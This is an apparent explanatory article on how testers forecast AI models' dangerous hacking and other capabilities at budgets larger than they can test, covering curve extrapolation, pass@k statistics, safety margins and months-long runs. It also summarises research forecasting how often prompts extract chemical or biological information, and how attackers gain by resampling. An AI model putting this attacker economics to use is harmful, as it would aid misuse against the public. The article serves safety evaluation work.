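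Hard tasks are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular hacking test would require unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid for them too.

An evaluator who is short of money may drop the most expensive tasks, which tend to be the hardest. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated evaluators testing steadily improving models from 2025 to 2030 to detect when a model could do tasks that take a person about two weeks. In the data behind the simulation, a task that took a person twice as long cost about twice as much to run. Evaluators who used a weighted benchmark score and dropped the hardest tasks to save money detected the change late or never. Those who estimated the model's time horizon from a fitted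 curve of success against task length detected it on time, even with much smaller budgets.

That is a good argument for fitting curves, but the simulation favours the method. Bova gave every simulated model a success curve of exactly the shape that the second group fitted. All the curves also had the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied a lot.

### Fitting a line and extending it

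To extrapolate, a tester measures the capability curve at budgets they can test and projects it to the attacker's budget. The tester first needs scores at several budgets from the same model, tasks and set-up. One run per task at the largest of these budgets is enough, because the tester can read the results for smaller budgets from its log.

*Beyond Success Rate* gives two reasons to be careful when reasoning about untested budgets. On a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used, so a curve that mixed the models would suggest that using more tokens lowers the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from extra budget on the hacking challenges in Cybench, but its runs had stopped at a low limit.

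Separate runs at each budget give noisier curves. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds per task and summarised each setting by five successful runs. Of the 40 curves, one for each combination of model and competition, 17 got worse at some point as the time increased.

Next, the tester plots the score against the logarithm of the budget. The result is often close to a straight line because, as AISI explains, each larger budget lets the model solve more of the tasks that need more computation. If the tasks' requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase adds the same number of solved tasks. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the same pattern in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, which models reasoning as a search through linked skills. In their theory, reasoning can also produce new abilities abruptly, which a straight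 line can't predict.

The third step is to estimate the slope and its error. The invented model from the first section solves 2 of 100 dangerous tasks at $10, 10 at $100 and 18 at $1,000, a slope of 8 tasks per tenfold increase in budget. It solves 16 more tasks at $1,000 than at $10, but on another 100 tasks of the same kind the gain could easily have been 12 or 20. That puts the slope between 6 and 10.

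The last step is to extend the line from $1,000 to $10 million, which is four tenfold increases. This gives 18 + 4 × 6 = 42 tasks at the low end and 18 + 4 × 10 = 58 at the high end. The range of slopes, 6 to 10, covers only about one standard error on each side. A 95% range would run from about 4.4 to 11.6, which gives 36 to 64 tasks.

| What happens above $1,000 | Solved at $10,000 | Solved at $10 million | Budget that reaches 25 |
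|---|---|---|---|
| 6 more tasks per tenfold increase | 24 | 42 | about $14,700 |
| 8 more tasks per tenfold increase | 26 | 50 | about $7,500 |
| 10 more tasks per tenfold increase | 28 | 58 | about $5,000 |
| 8 more tasks, then a plateau at $10,000 | 26 | 26 | about $7,500 |
| Plateau at $1,000 | 18 | 18 | never |

The two plateaus fall far outside the range of 36 to 64. The statistical error of a fit covers only the noise in the slope and assumes the line continues, so a tester who reports "50, give or take 14" leaves out the larger uncertainty. It is better to report the plateau cases next to the projection.

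The budget at which the model reaches the threshold of 25 is much easier to estimate than its score at $10 million. If the line continues at all, the three slopes put that budget between $5,000 and $15,000, about ten times the largest budget tested. The tester could check this by allowing $15,000 for each of the 82 unsolved tasks, which would cost up to $1.23 million, and could stop as soon as the model had solved seven of them.

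### Curves that bend or start late

Some evidence suggests that extending a straight-line trend to larger budgets overestimates performance. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions with Elo, a chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Taking the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of the smaller batch. The agents kept improving across the whole range, but by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in the combined results.

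A projection from the agents' earlier progress would have been too high. In a safety test, that error is less dangerous because it leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones. The result also shows that an attacker can keep improving after progress in a single long run slows. Once an agent gains less than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, an attacker who can recognise the best solution does better by starting several fresh runs.

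A success curve can also stay at zero until the budget is large. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, a tester who plotted only completed attacks up to 10 million tokens would have seen a flat line at zero and projected zero at every larger budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps each model completed would have shown the progress. Partial scores like this are especially useful for long tasks, where complete successes may appear only at the largest budgets tested.

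An older model's slope is a poor substitute for measuring the new model. Ruiloba Portilla found that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. For example, the early plateaus that AISI saw on hacking tasks until late 2025 poorly predicted how later models would perform.

### What ten failures prove

A tester can also ask what would happen if an attacker simply tried again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

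> 1 − (1 − p)^k

The difficulty is finding p when every attempt has failed. Ten failures out of ten don't show that p is zero. If p were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the tester can only rule out values above that. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is

> p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is large. To exclude a success rate of 1 in 200, the tester needs about 600 failures.

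The table shows what this means for an attacker who can make 100 attempts, assuming that each attempt costs $50.

| Failures in a row | Cost of the test | Highest p not ruled out | Attacker's chance of success at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | $5,000 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 598 | $29,900 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 5,840 | $292,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A tester needs to make far more attempts than the attacker. If all 100 of the tester's attempts fail, the tester can't rule out that the attacker's next 100 attempts have a 95% chance of success. To rule out a chance above 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, even for a single task.

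Combining results from many tasks doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. Those 1,000 failures limit its average success rate to about 0.3%. But the model could still have a 26% success rate on one task and zero on the other 99, and an attacker who wanted that one task done would probably succeed within a few tries.

### Attempts that share the same weakness

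The formula assumes that all attempts at a task have the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. But an average success rate can include targets that no number of attempts would breach. Suppose one target in five has a flaw that the model can find and each attempt on it succeeds 10% of the time, while attempts on the rest always fail. The average success rate is 2%, and at that rate the formula gives an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The real chance for a randomly chosen target is about 20%.

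A failed attempt can also change the chance that later ones succeed. They become more likely to succeed if the attacker reads the log and writes a better prompt, and less likely if a defender notices the failed run and fixes the flaw.

Making many attempts helps only someone who can tell which one worked, and checking can cost far more than the inference. Suppose an attacker's model proposes laboratory procedures at $50 of inference each, one in 200 works, and each takes a $2,000 experiment to check. The average cost of a success is then 200 × $2,050, or $410,000. Experiments account for $400,000 of that, so a larger inference budget would barely help the attacker.

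People who can't check a model's answers sometimes sample several and take the most common one. According to Brown's Stanford slides, this raised the Minerva model's score on a set of math problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but such gains level off before 100 samples. This method also can't identify a right answer that appears once in 200 tries, because some wrong answer will probably appear more often.

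### How accurate forecasts have been

The simplest way to forecast repeated attempts is to measure the success rate in a small sample and put it into the formula for the chance of at least one success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this method is biased. If a model's true success rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts all fail. The tester would then estimate the success rate as zero and forecast no successes in 100 attempts, when at least one is almost certain. Averaged over many such tests, the forecast would be about 65% instead of nearly 100%, a dangerous error because it understates what the model can do.

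*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested better methods on existing data with 10,000 attempts at each problem. The researchers used small samples to predict the share of problems that a model solves within up to 1,000 attempts, then compared the predictions with the full data. One common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of the number of attempts. It did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%.

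Their own method assumes that the success rates of different problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits that distribution to the number of successes on each problem. It also moves attempts from easy problems to the hardest ones, which matter most when the number of attempts is large. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the forecast for 1,000 attempts had a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for an older method. This test favored the new method because the simulated success rates were uniform, and the uniform distribution is a beta distribution. On the real data, the new method was the most accurate overall.

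Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, asked how much such forecasts depend on the assumed distribution. Suppose a model attempts each task once and solves 10% of them. It may have a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, in which case 100 attempts per task would solve nearly all of them. Or it may always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't raise the success rate. Testing a million more tasks once each can't distinguish these possibilities, but a second attempt at each task can. Singh and Singh prove more generally that data from n attempts per task determine the success rate for up to n attempts, but usually only narrow it to a range for larger numbers of attempts, however many tasks are tested.

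They calculated this range for four sets of results from Meta's Llama 3 models, using the same kind of data with 10,000 attempts per problem. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Model and problems | From the full data | Range from 16 attempts per problem | Range from 64 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
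| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests (programming) | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts made a big difference, but these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so that chance doesn't affect the counts. Singh and Singh also give a cruder guarantee for a real test with a limited number of problems. For the smaller model on 128 MATH problems with 16 attempts each, the guarantee is only that between practically 0% and 42% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. So without further assumptions, such a test can't rule out that 1,000 attempts would solve everything.

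They also checked the beta method, using 64 attempts per problem. On three of the four sets, it overestimated the share of unsolved problems by 1 to 4 percentage points, making the models look slightly weaker than they were. On GSM8K, it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved, when the best estimate was 0.21%. The predicted failure rate was therefore about 200 times too low, although the predicted share solved was off by only 0.2 percentage points. The error came from a single problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It would barely affect an average score, but it would matter a great deal to an attacker who needed that problem solved.

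Forecasts of very rare events are rougher. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely the most effective of up to 90,000 prompts would be to get dangerous chemical or biological information out of a model. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, the average error in predicting the risk from the most effective prompt was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A tenfold error in the success rate means a tenfold error in the cost per success, so an attack forecast to cost $10,000 might cost $1,000.

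Kazdan and colleagues assume independent attempts, which excludes agents that learn from feedback. They also note that AI companies may need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond the range tested in the study. Jones and colleagues also studied attackers who don't adapt. Neither study shows how well a tester could predict what an agent will do at the end of a long hacking run.

### What AISI is developing

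AISI is working on forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but lists whether this is possible as an open question. It hasn't published a method or any forecast errors. Finding its "minimum informative budgets", at which the set of tasks a model can solve stops growing, is a more modest goal. If testers count only tasks solved in at least two runs, as McFadyen and colleagues do, one lucky run can't make the set seem to be still growing. But they could then miss a task that the model can solve only rarely, such as once in 200 attempts.

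In the meantime, testers can do a simple check based on AISI's finding that tasks that take humans longer need more tokens. If a model needed at least 5 million tokens for a two-hour hacking task, then by AISI's power law it would need between about 41 million and 100 million for a 40-hour task. A tester who stopped at 10 million could conclude almost nothing about the model's ability from its failure on the longer task. The check can show that a budget is too small, but not that it is large enough, because even 100 million tokens could be too few.

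### A few very large runs

Testers can run a small number of tasks with large budgets instead of projecting the results. AISI already uses very large budgets for the hardest tasks. One success shows that the model can do that task, but five unsuccessful runs are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

Large runs can also test a projection. For the invented model, the line predicts 34 solved tasks at $100,000 per task, including 16 of the 82 that the model couldn't solve for $1,000. The tester could pick 13 of those 82 at random and spend up to $100,000 on each. If the line is right, the chance that the model fails all 13 is only about 5%, so 13 failures would be fairly good evidence that the curve has bent below the line. This test costs at most $1.3 million, compared with $8.2 million for all 82 tasks. The tester has to pick at random because the model might fail the 13 hardest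 tasks even if the projection is correct.

### Leaving a margin

A company can also treat a model as dangerous before it reaches the threshold. OpenAI already applies safety margins, but a margin for untested budgets needs a size. One way to set it is

> margin = highest plausible slope × log10(attacker's budget ÷ cap)

The invented model has a cap of $1,000 and a highest plausible slope of 10 tasks per tenfold increase in budget. A gang that would spend $50,000 has 50 times the cap, so the margin is 10 × log10(50), or about 17 tasks. With a threshold of 25, a model with that slope would count as safe only if it solved fewer than 8 tasks at $1,000. The invented model solves 18, so it would need safeguards.

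The margin grows quickly with the attacker's budget. Against a state with $10 million it would be 40 tasks, which is more than the threshold, so no score at $1,000 could clear a model with that slope. If the price of inference falls 13-fold in a year, the gang can buy 13 times as much, and a claim that has to hold for that year needs another 11 tasks of margin. This brings the total against the gang to 28, which is also more than the threshold. Margins are therefore practical when the cap is already fairly close to the attacker's budget. Otherwise, the size of the margin is a reason to raise the cap.

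The simplest alternative is to claim nothing beyond the tested budget, as in "The model solved 18 of 100 tasks at up to $1,000 each, and its score was still rising." This is accurate, but a company can't use it to decide whether to add safeguards against the gang. Singh and Singh recommend reporting measurements, the range the data allow, and forecasts that depend on a model as separate kinds of evidence. For the invented model, a tester could report 18 tasks as measured, 42 to 58 at $10 million if the gains continue, and still 18 if they stop at once. The company would then have to say which of these it is relying on.

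### Runs that last for months

Long runs cost money, and they also take time that a tester may not have. Brown concludes in the slides that, for a model that works for months, the only way to know for sure how it will behave after a month is to run it for a month.

A year-long run could be even harder to project. Over that time an agent might build its own tools and learn how a particular target works, so its progress in the first week may not predict its progress in the eleventh month. It might equally fill its notes with early mistakes and make little progress. A tester can't determine which will happen from a smooth curve over the first 100 hours.

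Testers could gain some time by starting earlier. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing during training, rather than just before release. Testers could also keep the longest runs going after release, and the company could restrict a closed model if a run succeeded in, say, its sixth month.
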